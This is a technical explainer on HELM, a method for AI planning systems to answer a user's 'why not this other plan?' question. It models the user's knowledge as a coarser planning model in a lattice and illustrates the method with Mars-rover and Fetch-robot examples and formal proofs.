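# Explaining a plan at the right level of detail to a user whose expertise is unknown

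## What is the problem, and why does an unknown listener make it hard?

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence concerned with programs that find a sequence of actions leading from a starting situation to a goal. Researchers in explainable planning, a newer field within it, study how such a program can explain its plan to the people who supervise it or work alongside it. Hierarchical Expertise-Level Modeling (HELM) is a method from this field for cases where a user asks why the program did not choose some other plan, and the user's understanding of the task is unknown.

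Sreedharan, Srivastava and Kambhampati (2021), in *Using state abstractions to compute personalized contrastive explanations for AI agent behavior*, give the example of a rover on Mars. A sandstorm could yield valuable data, and the rover proposes to drive back to its base before going to a vantage point to observe the storm. Someone in mission control expected it to go straight to the vantage point and asks why it does not. The rover could truthfully answer that it must first drop off its collected samples at the base, or that its model of motor needs recalibration every 20 miles, which is done at the base. For planning purposes, both reasons are equally valid. But the rover does not know whether the person asking is an operator, who may find the first reason easier to follow, or an engineer, who may get more out of the second.

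Sreedharan and colleagues reject giving everyone every detail, even though it would remove the need to guess the listener's expertise. Extra detail takes effort to process and, in the worst case, leaves the listener overwhelmed and confused. Giving everyone the simplest answer fails for a different reason, which writing out the rover's task will show.

### Planning models and plans

A planning program works on a planning model, which is a formal description of a task. The model lists the facts that can be true, the actions with their preconditions and effects, the starting state and the goal. A fact that actions can change, such as "battery above 75%", is called a fluent. A state is the set of fluents that are true at one moment. An action's preconditions are the fluents that must be true before it can happen, and its effects are the fluents it makes true (add effects) or false (delete effects).

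In a simplified version of the rover task, Sreedharan and colleagues define the action of sampling rock at location w1 roughly as follows.

| Part of the action | Fluents |
|---|---|
| Preconditions | battery above 75%; rover at w1; rover has a storage unit; storage unit empty |
| Add effects | rover has a rock sample; storage unit full |
| Delete effects | storage unit empty; battery above 75% |

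If a state *s* contains all the preconditions of an action *a*, then carrying out *a* produces the new state (*s* ∪ add(*a*)) − del(*a*), which is *s* with the add effects put in and then the delete effects taken out. A plan is a sequence of actions, and it solves the model if every action's preconditions hold when that action is carried out and the last state contains every fluent in the goal.

Suppose the rover starts at a location w0 with its battery at or below the 75% threshold, and the goal is to have a rock sample. Its four-step plan is to drive from w0 to the lander, which serves as the base, perform a reset there, drive to w1, and sample the rock. The reset makes "battery above 75%" true, so all four preconditions of sampling hold by the last step. Anyone who doesn't know about the battery requirement will think two of these steps are wasted.

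### Facts, foils and contrastive questions

The operator is asking a contrastive question, "why P rather than Q?", where P is what the rover plans to do and Q is what the operator expected. The philosopher Peter Lipton called P the fact and Q the foil. The terms reached artificial intelligence largely through *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017), a review that drew on more than 250 publications about how people explain things to one another. Here, a foil is always an alternative plan that the user expected and asks about.

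Miller's central finding is that people explain why an event happened instead of some alternative, called the foil, even when the question doesn't name it. The same event therefore needs different explanations depending on the foil. In his example, "because she was hot" is a good answer to "Why did Elizabeth open the door?" if the foil is leaving the door closed, but a poor one if the foil is turning on the air conditioning, since being hot would explain that just as well.

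Two of Miller's reasons for taking contrast seriously matter for planning. The first is that a contrastive question is usually easier to answer than a plain one, because the explainer only has to find a difference between the two cases. Miller imagines a program that sorts pictures of arthropods into spiders, beetles, bees and flies. To explain why a picture shows a beetle rather than a spider, the program can just mention the six legs, whereas a full explanation would also need to cover the eyes, the wings and the lack of a stinger. The second reason, which HELM depends on, is that a person who names a foil implicitly points to the part of the model they don't understand.

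Miller reports that Van Bouwel and Weber reject the view that all why-questions are contrastive. They hold that some are about a plain fact and have no hidden foil. In their view, people ask these out of curiosity about how something fits into the world, and ask contrastive questions when something unexpected happens. The dispute matters little for HELM, because its user is surprised by the plan and states the alternative outright. Lipton also required that the fact and foil have largely similar histories, so that the differences stand out. Two plans for the same task easily meet this condition because they start from the same situation and aim at the same goal.

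Contrastive explanations are easy to confuse with counterfactual ones. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) defines a counterfactual explanation as one that explores what small change to the input would have led to a different outcome, and a contrastive explanation as one that clarifies the difference between two outcomes. A bank's software gives a counterfactual explanation when it tells a rejected applicant what income would have secured the loan. The software has to find that alternative case itself, whereas in HELM the user supplies it.

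The two listeners can be told apart by their foils. In the simplified rover task, a naive observer proposes that the rover drive from w0 to w1 and sample the rock. An engineer who knows about the energy requirement proposes that it drive to w1, take in energy from the solar cells, and then sample. The rover can answer the naive observer by explaining that sampling needs the battery above 75%. This doesn't answer the engineer, whose plan already allows for it. The engineer needs to know that drawing on the solar cells requires activated panels and that this rover's panels are not activated, which is irrelevant to the naive observer's plan. An answer at the wrong level of detail may therefore leave the listener's question unanswered.

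### Model reconciliation and its assumptions

HELM grew out of model reconciliation, an earlier proposal to explain a plan by telling the user where their model of the task differs from the system's. In *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017) objected that planning systems had mostly justified their plans in terms of their own models, a practice they called a soliloquy. That may serve an expert debugging the system, but most people have a different model of the task, and the best plan in the system's model may look foolish in theirs.

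Their example is the Fetch, a mobile robot that must tuck its arm and lower its torso before it moves, or else it may topple. Tucking the arm also lowers the torso. When asked to carry a block to another place, the robot plans to pick up the block, tuck its arm, move, and put the block down. The human does not know that moving has these preconditions and sees no reason for the robot to tuck its arm. Telling the human that moving requires a tucked arm is enough to make the robot's plan optimal in the human's model too.

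Formally, let C(π, M) be the cost of plan π in model M, and C*(M) the cost of the cheapest plan in M. The robot's plan π is optimal in its own model, so C(π, M_R) = C*(M_R), but in the human's model M_H it may cost more than the cheapest plan or fail altogether. An explanation is a set of changes to M_H, each in agreement with the robot's model, that narrows the gap between C(π, M) and C*(M). Chakraborti and colleagues call it complete if the gap closes entirely. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024), a later book, defines an explanation as a model update after which the robot's optimal plan is also optimal in the human's model, so every explanation is complete in the earlier sense.

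A complete explanation can fail once the human learns more. Suppose the human later learns that moving also requires a lowered torso, but still does not know that tucking lowers it. The robot's plan then looks wrong again, because the human thinks the robot should crouch after tucking. Chakraborti and colleagues therefore also define monotonic explanations, which no later correction can undo. In the Fetch example, the shortest monotonic explanation has two parts: tucking lowers the torso, and moving requires a lowered torso.

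*The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) notes that the 2017 formulation leaves the foil, the alternative plan the user has in mind, implicit, while later work has the user state it. To close the cost gap, an explanation must rule out every lower-cost alternative the human might have thought of, and checking this takes a lot of computation. On one problem from BlocksWorld, a standard test task about stacking blocks, Chakraborti and colleagues found that the search for the shortest complete explanation took 18 seconds when the two models differed in three places and 6,850 seconds when they differed in ten. The explanations themselves stayed short. In another set of BlocksWorld problems with ten differences, two or three corrections were enough.

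This method relies on two assumptions, and HELM drops both. The first is that the system has the user's model, M_H. The search for the shortest complete explanation starts from M_H and edits it step by step, so it can't run without it. The second is that the user's model has the same level of detail as the system's. Chakraborti and colleagues acknowledged that in practice the system would have to learn the human's model, and that the learned model might be at another level of abstraction, but they set these complications aside to concentrate on generating explanations. They also noted that doctors disclose different amounts to patients and to fellow doctors.

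The second assumption fails in the rover example, which is an ordinary case. The naive observer's model of the task leaves out the battery level entirely. To add it, the rover has to explain together that the level is too low at the start, that sampling requires a higher level, and that a reset at the lander restores it. If the rover explained only the first two, its own plan would no longer work in the observer's model either.

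*Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021) proposes an alternative to repairing the user's model. It accepts that the user and system may hold different models, but treats the user's question as a constraint to add to the planning problem. If the user asks "Why not go straight there?", the system looks for a plan in which the rover does go straight there. This suits a user who wants to explore what their suggestion would lead to, while HELM is for a user who lacks a fact that would have ruled the suggestion out.

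### The idea of HELM and its history

HELM represents the user's understanding as a coarser version of the system's own planning model, with some fluents missing. The system does not know which ones, so it considers a family of such versions, arranged in a lattice from the most detailed to the coarsest. The user's question implies that they believe the foil would work, so the system can rule out every version in which it fails. It then searches the remaining versions for the minimum-cost set of missing fluents that would make the foil fail once the user knew about them. The method assumes only that the user's model is somewhere in the family, which is weaker than assuming that the system knows the model. This is still a substantial assumption, because in its basic form the method allows for a user who is ignorant of parts of the task but not one who has false beliefs about it.

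The same three researchers, then all at Arizona State University, have developed the method over several papers. A first version appeared in February 2018 as *Hierarchical Expertise-Level Modeling for User Specific Robot-Behavior Explanations*. That year's conference paper, *Hierarchical Expertise Level Modeling for User Specific Contrastive Explanations*, left two tasks for later work, handling users whose models are wrong as well as coarse and running studies with people. The 2021 journal article did both. It also covered foils that would work but cost more than the system's plan, and cases where designers know that some concepts are harder for users than others. In 2025, Sreedharan, Srivastava and Kambhampati generalised the approach to other ways of simplifying a model in *Explain It as Simple as Possible, but No Simpler*.

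Sreedharan and colleagues regard HELM as a special case of model reconciliation in which the only permitted change is to put a missing fluent back. In their 2021 article, they argue that answering only the foils the user has raised keeps explanations shorter and lets the method handle larger problems. They also concede that its explanations can be much larger than those of earlier reconciliation methods, because the system describes every use of a fluent in its model, including uses the user already knows. The first effect dominates when a plan has many possible foils and the user cares about one of them, and the second dominates when the missing fluent appears in many actions.

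An explanation that answers only the user's foils shows the user that those suggestions fail, but it also leaves them with no assurance that the rover's plan is the best one, or even a sensible one. A complete explanation in the 2017 sense does give that assurance, within the user's corrected model. In HELM, "complete" means only that every foil the user has raised has failed, so a user who thinks of another has to ask again.

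This is because HELM is designed to answer only the second half of "why P and not Q?". For the first half, Sreedharan and colleagues point to existing techniques that trace causal links, showing which later precondition or goal each action serves. Such a technique would justify the rover's reset by showing that it provides the charge needed for sampling. They suggest that the lattice could help here too, by letting the system state these links using higher-level concepts. They also suggest that when a user asks how an action can go ahead although one of its preconditions seems not to hold, the system could move to the first model in the lattice that contains the fluent in question. The article's experiments test neither proposal.

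## How is a user's understanding represented as a coarser planning model?

HELM represents the naive observer with a planning model that has the same actions as the rover's own model but omits the battery fluents. The operation that produces this coarser model is called projection.

### Deleting fluents from a model

Projecting a planning model means deleting a chosen set of fluents, Λ, from the starting state, the goal, and the preconditions and effects of every action. A state *s* becomes *s* − Λ. Sreedharan and colleagues (2021) illustrate this by deleting "battery above 75%" and "storage unit full" from the rock-sampling action.

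| Part of the action | Rover's model | After projection |
|---|---|---|
| Preconditions | battery above 75%; rover at w1; rover has a storage unit; storage unit empty | rover at w1; rover has a storage unit; storage unit empty |
| Add effects | rover has a rock sample; storage unit full | rover has a rock sample |
| Delete effects | storage unit empty; battery above 75% | storage unit empty |

The article's version of the projected action also lacks the precondition "storage unit empty". This looks like a mistake, since that fluent isn't in Λ and the delete effects still include it.

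"Storage unit full" and "storage unit empty" are separate fluents, so deleting one leaves the other in place. Someone who plans with the projected model still knows that the rover can't sample rock twice without emptying its storage unit in between. The designer would have to delete both fluents to represent a person who knows nothing about the storage limit.

Projection can also be seen as merging states in the model's transition system, a graph with a node for every state and an arrow for every action that leads from one state to another. If projection removes the fluent for whether the battery is above 75%, two states that differ only in that fluent become a single state, which keeps the arrows of both. Rock sampling is then possible from the merged state if it was possible from either of the original two.

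### Why every working plan survives

Projection produces a plan-preserving abstraction, a coarser model in which every plan that worked in the original still works. This is the first theorem in the 2021 article. The papers call a plan-preserving model "complete", a use of the word unrelated to the complete explanations of model reconciliation.

Suppose an action *a* can go ahead in state *s* of the detailed model. All its preconditions are then in *s*, and deleting Λ from both sides keeps this true:

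pre(*a*) ⊆ *s* implies pre(*a*) − Λ ⊆ *s* − Λ.

So the projected action can go ahead in the projected state. In the detailed model, *a* produces the state *s*′ = (*s* ∪ add(*a*)) − del(*a*). In the coarser model, it produces

((*s* − Λ) ∪ (add(*a*) − Λ)) − (del(*a*) − Λ) = *s*′ − Λ,

which is just *s*′ with the fluents in Λ deleted. The same step applies to each action in turn, so the plan runs to its end in the coarser model and passes through the projected version of every state it passed through before. If its last state contained the whole goal *G*, the projected last state contains *G* − Λ, which is the goal of the coarser model.

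The 2021 article also allows negative preconditions, which are fluents that must be false before an action can happen. The proof covers them because if none of them is in *s*, then none of those that remain after removing Λ is in *s* − Λ. The published proof sketch reverses the inclusion between state and preconditions, but the theorem is correct.

A plan that works in the coarser model may fail in the detailed one, and HELM depends on this. For example, the naive observer's foil fails in the rover's model but works in the projected one, where the three remaining preconditions all hold. Making a model coarser can add plans but never removes any, and the added plans are the ones a less informed person would wrongly expect to work. If every plan in the coarser model had to work in the detailed one, the coarser model could not represent this person, because it could not contain a mistaken foil.

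Sreedharan and colleagues point out that settling for this one-sided guarantee also keeps the construction simple. Much of the earlier work on designing abstractions edited the transition system directly or needed a more expressive planning language. Projection instead produces an ordinary planning model, with exactly one for each choice of Λ. Their general definition of an abstraction is looser and admits any model that has a counterpart for every transition in the original, even if it also has extra transitions.

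If a foil fails in a coarser model, it must also fail in the detailed one, so the system can demonstrate the failure in simple terms without misleading the user. In their 2025 article, Sreedharan and colleagues require this of any simplification they use in an explanation. They call a simplification "universally sound" if every limit on cost or on the chance of success that holds in the simplified model also holds in the original.

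### Actions that cannot go ahead

The proof assumes, as the 2021 article does, that a plan fails as soon as one of its actions has an unmet precondition. In their 2018 conference paper, Sreedharan and colleagues instead assumed that such an action leaves the state unchanged and the plan continues. Under that rule, plain deletion can break a working plan.

In an invented example, a rover stands at location w1 with a charged battery and an empty storage unit, and its goal is to have a rock sample. Its plan is to sample soil and then rock. Sampling soil would fill the storage unit, and it requires an attached scoop, which this rover lacks. Deleting the fluent "scoop attached" gives a coarser model in which sampling soil no longer requires a scoop.

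| Model | 2018 rule | 2021 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed model | Soil sampling does nothing and rock sampling succeeds, so the plan works. | Soil sampling cannot go ahead, so the plan fails. |
| "Scoop attached" deleted | Soil sampling fills the storage unit and rock sampling then does nothing, so the plan fails. | Soil sampling fills the storage unit and rock sampling cannot go ahead, so the plan fails. |

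Under the 2018 rule, the plan worked only because its first action had no effect. Deleting the precondition lets that action take effect, and it then interferes with the second. Under the 2021 rule, the plan never worked, so projection did not make it fail.

The fix in the 2018 example was to make an action's effects non-deterministic whenever projection removes one of its preconditions. For instance, emptying the storage unit requires the unit to be full. Without the fluent "storage unit full", the action may or may not make "storage unit empty" true. The same change would fix the soil example, because soil sampling might then fill the storage unit or do nothing, and if it does nothing, the plan still reaches its goal.

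For their 2018 experiments, however, Sreedharan and colleagues used plain deletion. They considered this safe because the test tasks had no negative preconditions and no conditional effects (effects that occur only in certain states). But plain deletion fails in the soil example, which has neither, so their reason isn't enough under the rule they had stated. This probably didn't affect the results, because planning programs normally produce plans in which every action can be carried out, and the proof above holds for those plans under both rules.

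The change of rule also explains why the 2021 version of the rover example leaves out a step of the foil. The foil in the 2018 paper has three steps: drive from w0 to w1, drive from the lander to w1, and sample the rock. By the second step the rover is already at w1, so it can't set off from the lander. Under the 2018 rule, the plan skips this step and continues. Under the 2021 rule, the step would make the foil fail for a reason unrelated to the battery.

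### Arranging the models in a lattice

Sreedharan and colleagues arrange the projected models in a model lattice, which has four parts:

- a set of models, which are the nodes;
- the fluents that a user might lack;
- edges, each linking a model to the one that results from deleting a single fluent;
- a label on each edge naming that fluent.

The system's own model is at the bottom, and the models become coarser towards the top. Deleting the same fluents in a different order produces the same model, and deleting a fluent twice is the same as deleting it once. Each node therefore corresponds to one set of missing fluents, however many routes lead to it.

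In the 2021 rover example, the user's model might lack any combination of five fluents: "battery above 25%", "battery above 50%", "battery above 75%", "storage unit full" and "solar panels activated". A full lattice has one model for each subset of these, or 2⁵ = 32 models, ranging from the rover's own model, which includes all five fluents, to one that lacks them all.

Each additional fluent doubles the number of models. A designer can limit the number by deleting predicates instead of individual fluents. A predicate is a template, such as "rover *r* is at location *w*", that yields one fluent for each pair of rover and location, so deleting it removes all of those fluents. Sreedharan and colleagues used 12 predicates in their tests on a standard rover task, and a full lattice over them would still have 4,096 models.

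Concretization moves down an edge of the lattice by putting a fluent back into a coarser model. For a fluent *p*, the operation γₚ returns the model that becomes the current one when *p* is deleted. If the lattice has no such model, for example because *p* was never missing, γₚ changes nothing. Concretization restores every use of the fluent together: its initial value, its place in the goal if it has one, and its role in each action that requires or changes it. The system can take its explanation directly from the restored parts of the model. With other kinds of abstraction, it may need a separate method to turn the fluents into a message.

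For most of the 2021 article, the lattice must also be "proposition-conserving": if a model lacks a fluent, an edge labelled with that fluent leads into it from below, so the system can put back any missing fluent directly and in any order. Suppose a lattice contains only the rover's model, a model that lacks "battery above 75%", and a model that lacks both that fluent and "storage unit full". The coarsest model then has an edge for putting back "storage unit full" but none for putting back the battery fluent alone, because no model in the lattice lacks only "storage unit full". Adding one would supply the missing edge. Designers sometimes leave such models out on purpose, to introduce easy concepts before hard ones.

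The structure called a "lattice" in HELM is not always one in the mathematical sense, which requires any two members to have both a meet and a join. In HELM, the meet of two models lacks only the fluents that both lack, and the join lacks every fluent that either lacks. A proposition-conserving family always contains the meet, because the system can start from either model and restore fluents until only the shared gaps remain. It may not contain the join. For example, if a designer is sure that nobody lacks both the storage fluent and the solar-panel fluent, the family has models without one or the other but none without both. It then has several coarsest models and no single top, as does the rover lattice that Sreedharan and colleagues draw. They note that the strict name is a meet-semilattice. A full lattice always has a single top and is a lattice in the ordinary sense.

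### What the designer supplies, and what a model assumes about a person

The designer provides the detailed planning model and the coarsest models that might describe a user, and the program can generate the models in between. For a full lattice, the designer does this by listing the fluents a user might lack. In the rover example, the designer assumes that a user may not know about the rover's energy requirements, solar cells or storage, but knows everything else.

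According to Sreedharan and colleagues, making the lattice proposition-conserving requires no further knowledge of the user, but the list of fluents already contains a good deal of that knowledge. Suppose an observer doesn't realise that the rover must be at w1 to sample the rock there, and suggests sampling it from w0. If the fluent for being at w1 isn't on the list, every model in the lattice keeps the requirement, and this foil fails in all of them. The system then has no model in which the observer's suggestion makes sense. A longer list helps prevent this but makes the lattice larger.

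Each model in the lattice represents a possible user who knows the starting value of every fluent it includes and every action that requires or changes that fluent, but knows none of this about the fluents it omits. The lattice therefore has no model for someone who knows that driving drains the battery but not that sampling needs a high charge, although such partial knowledge must be common.

Projection deletes fluents but never actions, so even the coarsest model describes a user who knows every action the rover can perform. This user knows that the rover can take in energy from its solar cells, for example, but may not know what that action is for. A full lattice also includes models of unlikely users, such as one who knows which actions need the battery above 25% but has never heard of the 75% requirement. These extra models don't exclude anyone, but they make the family larger than the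 range of real users.

A user may know a fact even if its fluent is missing from the coarser model, because Sreedharan and colleagues intend that model to capture limits on the user's reasoning as well as on their information. An engineer who knows all about the battery may leave it out when thinking up an alternative in a hurry, and so propose the same foil as the naive observer. The rover would give both of them the same answer, though it would only remind the engineer of something they already knew. The 2025 article by Sreedharan and colleagues starts from the limit on reasoning, the gap between what a system and a person can work out from the same model.

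### Origins in planning and model checking

Planning programs used abstraction long before anyone used it to represent users. Sreedharan and colleagues trace it to Earl Sacerdoti's 1974 work on planning in a hierarchy of abstraction spaces. The term "projection" comes from research on pattern databases, which are tables of solutions to simplified versions of a problem. A planning program uses them to estimate how far it is from the goal. Every real plan also works in the simplified problem, so the shortest solution there is never longer than the shortest real one, and the estimate is never too high. HELM uses the same optimism to represent a person who overlooks obstacles.

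The method as a whole most closely resembles counterexample-guided abstraction refinement, which Edmund Clarke and colleagues introduced in 2000 for model checking, the automatic verification that a system can never reach a forbidden state. The verifier first checks a coarse model that allows everything the real system can do and possibly more. If the forbidden state cannot be reached in the coarse model, the real system is safe. If the verifier finds a route to it, called a counterexample, it tries that route on the detailed model. If the route fails there, it is spurious, and the verifier adds enough detail to the coarse model to block it and then checks again.

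A foil resembles a spurious counterexample because it works in the user's coarse model but fails in the detailed one. Concretization adds the detail that blocks it. Sreedharan and colleagues acknowledged this resemblance in their 2018 conference paper and explained how HELM differs from traditional counterexample-guided refinement. HELM assumes every foil is spurious, so it doesn't have to test the foil in the most detailed model, which can take a lot of computation. It also looks for the refinement that is least demanding for the user, which is less of a priority in traditional versions, because a person has to absorb the detail HELM adds.

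The largest difference is that in HELM the system cannot inspect the coarse model, which is in the user's head. It observes only the foil the user produces from that model. A verifier builds its own coarse model, so it can determine exactly what the model leaves out and inspect it after each refinement.

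## How can one explanation serve every user who might have asked?

The foil is the only clue the rover has to what a user knows. Suppose a user proposes driving straight from w0 to w1 and sampling the rock there. HELM gets from this foil to an answer in four steps:

1. Assume that the foil works in the user's own model.
2. Discard every model in the lattice in which the foil fails.
3. Of the models that remain, keep only the coarsest.
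4. Find the cheapest set of fluents that makes the foil fail in each of these coarsest models once the rover puts them back.

If the user raises several foils, the second step keeps only the models in which all of them work, and the fluents found in the fourth step must make every foil fail.

### Finding the coarsest models

In the full lattice for the rover example, the naive foil works in the 16 models that lack the fluent "battery above 75%" and fails in the 16 that include it. The coarsest model where it works lacks all five fluents on the designer's list. Sreedharan and colleagues call the coarsest models where the foil works the minimal abstracting set. In a full lattice, this set contains only the model at the top. In the smaller lattice they draw for this example, the foil works in seven models, and the set has two members.

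The program can find this set by testing the foil only in the lattice's coarsest models, without first generating the others. Projection never removes a working plan, so a foil that works in one model also works in every coarser one. Each remaining model is therefore either one of the coarsest models or below one in which the foil also works. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* describes this test as an extra localization step, needed when a lattice has several coarsest models. A full lattice doesn't need it, because a foil that works anywhere in the lattice also works at the top.

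In the fourth step, the program looks for an explanatory fluent set. A set of fluents *E* is explanatory for a model *M* if every foil fails in γ_E(*M*), the model you get by putting the fluents in *E* back into *M*. At least one such set always exists, because putting back every missing fluent produces the rover's own model, in which the foils fail. But that would give the user too much detail, so the program looks for the set that adds the least.

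Sreedharan and colleagues measure an explanation's size by counting the separate changes it makes to the user's model, though they acknowledge that how easily someone follows an explanation also depends on their mental load and familiarity with the concepts. In one of their test problems, a user thinks the rover can transmit soil data without first collecting a sample. Describing all 12 predicates that the user might lack would take 55 changes. The smallest explanation takes two changes and describes only the predicate for having analysed soil from a location.

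### Why the answer also works for better-informed users

The program looks for an explanation that works in the coarsest model, but the user's own model could be any of the 16 in which the naive foil works. Any explanation it finds also works in the user's model because, by Proposition 1 of the 2021 article, a set of fluents that is explanatory for one model is also explanatory for every more detailed version of that model.

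Let *D* be the set of fluents missing from the coarse model, and *D*_H the set missing from the user's model. The user's model is at least as detailed, so *D*_H ⊆ *D*. Once the rover has explained the fluents in *E*, the user lacks *D*_H − *E* and the coarse model lacks *D* − *E*. Removing the same fluents from both sets preserves the relation between them:

*D*_H − *E* ⊆ *D* − *E*.

The user's updated model is therefore still at least as detailed as the updated coarse model. If the foil worked in the user's updated model, it would also work in the updated coarse model, because projection preserves plans. But *E* makes the foil fail in the updated coarse model, so it must also fail in the user's.

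In *Why Couldn't You do that?*, Sreedharan, Srivastava and colleagues (2019) make this two-step argument for the related problem of explaining why a task has no solution. The argument needs a proposition-conserving lattice, in which the program can put back any missing fluent directly. It doesn't depend on why the foil fails, so it holds for any kind of coarser model that preserves plans and their order of detail.

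When the minimal abstracting set has several members, the explanation has to work in all of them, because the user's model lies at or below at least one member and the rover can't tell which. In their 2019 paper, Sreedharan and colleagues say that the user's model lies below every member, which isn't true in general. Suppose one coarsest model lacks the battery and storage fluents and another lacks the battery and solar-panel fluents. A user who knows about the panels but not batteries or storage is below only the first. The paper's result still holds, because an explanation that works in every member works in whichever one lies above the user.

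The rover's own plan also survives the explanation, because the user's updated model is still a projection of the rover's.

### The rover's answers to two foils

The engineer's foil adds a step to charge from the solar cells before sampling. It works in the 16 models that lack "solar panels activated", including the one at the top of the full lattice, so the program starts from the same coarsest model for both foils.

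Suppose the battery is at 60%, it stays above 50% on the drive to w1, and working solar cells could charge it fully. The table shows the result of adding each fluent alone back to the coarsest model.

| Fluent put back | Naive foil | Engineer's foil |
|---|---|---|
| Battery above 25% | works | works |
| Battery above 50% | works | works |
| Battery above 75% | fails at sampling, because the charge is too low | works, because the solar cells appear to supply the charge |
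| Storage unit full | works | works |
| Solar panels activated | works | fails at charging, because the panels are not activated |

The rover answers the naive foil by describing the 75% threshold. Its message could read: "My battery is below 75%. I need it above 75% to sample rock or soil, and a reset at the lander will get it there. Sampling rock brings it below 75% again." The user can see that the foil fails at its second step and why the rover goes to the lander. The user asked only about rock, but the message also mentions soil because concretization restores every use of a fluent.

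The answer to the engineer's foil could be, "I can take in energy from my solar cells only if the panels are activated, and they are not." It leaves out the 75% threshold because the panel fluent alone makes the foil fail.

Sreedharan and colleagues say that an explanation should give the facts about the restored fluents and also show how those fluents make the foil fail. In their 2025 article, they call this extra material an "explanatory witness". One example is a sample run of a plan that ends at the step where it fails. The user may need a witness if the foil is long, because they could know the missing fact and still not find the step it affects.

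Sreedharan and colleagues demonstrated the same contrast on a physical robot in their February 2018 version of the method. A Fetch robot had to put away groceries, including a jar of sugar that belonged on a high shelf. It found no way to pick up the jar that would let it reach the shelf, so it planned to have a person finish the job. A naive user asks only why the robot doesn't do it alone, and the explanation uses a single concept, whether a place is reachable. An expert suggests grasping the jar low down, and the explanation is that this grasp would make the robot collide with the table. The lattice for this demonstration was not proposition-conserving, and some of its models merged predicates instead of just deleting them, so the demonstration illustrates the idea but the proof above doesn't cover it.

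### Why not knowing the user costs nothing

Proposition 1 guarantees that the explanation works for the user, but it doesn't rule out that a better-informed user could manage with a less demanding one. In their 2021 article, Sreedharan and colleagues claim that this never happens with projected models of the kind they study. According to Proposition 6, a fluent set that is least demanding for the minimal abstracting set is also least demanding for the user, even though the rover has never seen the user's model.

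The reason is that, when actions have unconditional effects, a fluent's value at every step of a foil depends only on its own starting value and the actions in the foil. Each action makes the fluent true, makes it false or leaves it alone, whatever the values of the other fluents.

A fluent blocks a foil if an action in the foil, or the goal at the end, requires a value that the fluent doesn't have at that point. "Battery above 75%" blocks the naive foil because it is false when the rover comes to sample the rock. It doesn't block the engineer's foil, in which the charging step would make it true. A foil works in a model if no fluent in that model blocks it, and fails otherwise.

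Let *B*(π) be the set of all fluents that block a foil π. The foil and the rover's model fix this set, whoever is asking. Since the foil works in the user's model, that model can't contain any of the fluents that block it:

*B*(π) ⊆ *D*_H.

Now the rover explains the fluents in *E*, and the user lacks only *D*_H − *E*. The foil fails if at least one blocking fluent is no longer missing, which happens when *E* contains a member of *B*(π):

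*E* ∩ *B*(π) ≠ ∅.

The condition does not refer to *D*_H. If the foil works in a user's model, that user lacks all the blocking fluents, and explaining any one of them makes the foil fail. If each fluent also takes the same effort to explain to any user who lacks it, the explanation that takes the least effort is the same for every such user.

The same reasoning applies to a minimal abstracting set with several members, since the foil works in each of them and so each lacks every blocking fluent. As stated, Proposition 6 is narrower, because it assumes that every member of the set is a projection of the user's model. That assumption need not hold in the lattice that Sreedharan and colleagues draw for the rover, which has two coarsest models, but the derivation doesn't depend on it.

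Sreedharan and colleagues prove the proposition differently, in two steps. First, an explanation that works for the minimal abstracting set also works for the user, by Proposition 1. Second, any explanation that works for the user must also work for the minimal abstracting set, so the program can't miss a lower-cost explanation for that user. Only the second step depends on being able to treat fluents one at a time.

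They compare the result with "conformant explanations" from earlier work on model reconciliation, where the system has a set of possible user models. A conformant explanation works for every model in the set, but in that setting it is not guaranteed to be the shortest one for the actual user. HELM can guarantee the shortest explanation because the only change it allows to the user's model is restoring a missing fluent.

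### One foil needs one fluent

Explaining why a single foil fails always takes exactly one fluent. The foil fails in the rover's model, so at least one fluent blocks it, and explaining whichever of these is easiest to explain is enough. With no explanation, the foil would still work in the user's model.

The 2021 experiments are consistent with this. Sreedharan and colleagues ran 30 problems in each of five standard planning tasks, deleting whole predicates instead of individual fluents. With one foil, the minimal explanation averaged exactly one predicate in all five tasks. The derivation guarantees this result, so the figures are a check on the program and not independent evidence that explanations tend to be concise. A one-predicate explanation can still make a long message. On average, it took 3.58 changes to the user's model in the rover task, but 51.21 in Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing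 boxes.

When several fluents block a foil, the explanation leaves some of them out. Suppose the solar cells could charge the battery only to 70%. Both "solar panels activated" and "battery above 75%" would then block the engineer's foil, and the rover would describe whichever took fewer changes. If it described the panels, the engineer might suggest activating them first and then find that the rover still couldn't sample the rock.

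When there are several foils, the explanation must include at least one blocking fluent for each. A fluent's resolution set is the set of foils that fail once the rover puts that fluent back. If one user raises both the naive foil and the engineer's foil, the resolution set of "battery above 75%" contains only the naive foil, and that of "solar panels activated" contains only the engineer's foil, so the rover has to explain both fluents. If the user's second foil is instead to take a longer route to w1 before sampling, the battery fluent resolves both foils.

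Proposition 4, the union property, says that a set of fluents resolves the foils that its members resolve individually, and no others. For two fluents *p* and *q*,

R({*p*, *q*}) = R({*p*}) ∪ R({*q*}),

where R gives the resolution set. Any *n* foils therefore need at most *n* fluents, and fewer if some fluents resolve more than one foil. In the experiments, the cheapest explanation for four foils contained between 1.69 and 2.29 predicates on average, depending on the task. The union property also turns the choice of fluents into a known problem, covering a collection of items with the cheapest selection of sets, which determines how hard the search is.

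### What the guarantee assumes

The union property fails if an action's effects depend on the state in which the rover carries it out. Suppose the rover can always try to charge from its solar cells, but doing so raises the battery above 75% only if the panels are activated. The panel fluent is now a condition on the effect of charging rather than a precondition of it. The table shows the result of the engineer's foil for users who know about neither fluent, one, or both.

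| Fluents in the user's model | Engineer's foil |
|---|---|
| Neither | Works, because sampling appears to need no charge. |
| Battery above 75% only | Works, because charging appears to succeed whatever the state of the panels. |
| Solar panels activated only | Works, because the user sees that the panels are off but thinks sampling needs no charge. |
| Both | Fails, because charging has no effect and the battery is too low to sample. |

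A user with the coarsest model, who knows neither fluent, needs both to resolve the foil, because neither resolves it alone. An engineer who already knows about the battery needs only the panel fluent, so the shortest explanation depends on who is asking. Proposition 1 still holds as long as the coarser models preserve plans, so the longer explanation would also work for the engineer, but part of it would be redundant.

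The loss can also affect which fluents the program chooses. Suppose a third fluent blocks the foil on its own, and its cost is higher than the panel fluent's but lower than the combined cost of the panel and battery fluents. The program would choose the third fluent because it is the lowest-cost option for the coarsest model, and the engineer would have to absorb more changes than necessary.

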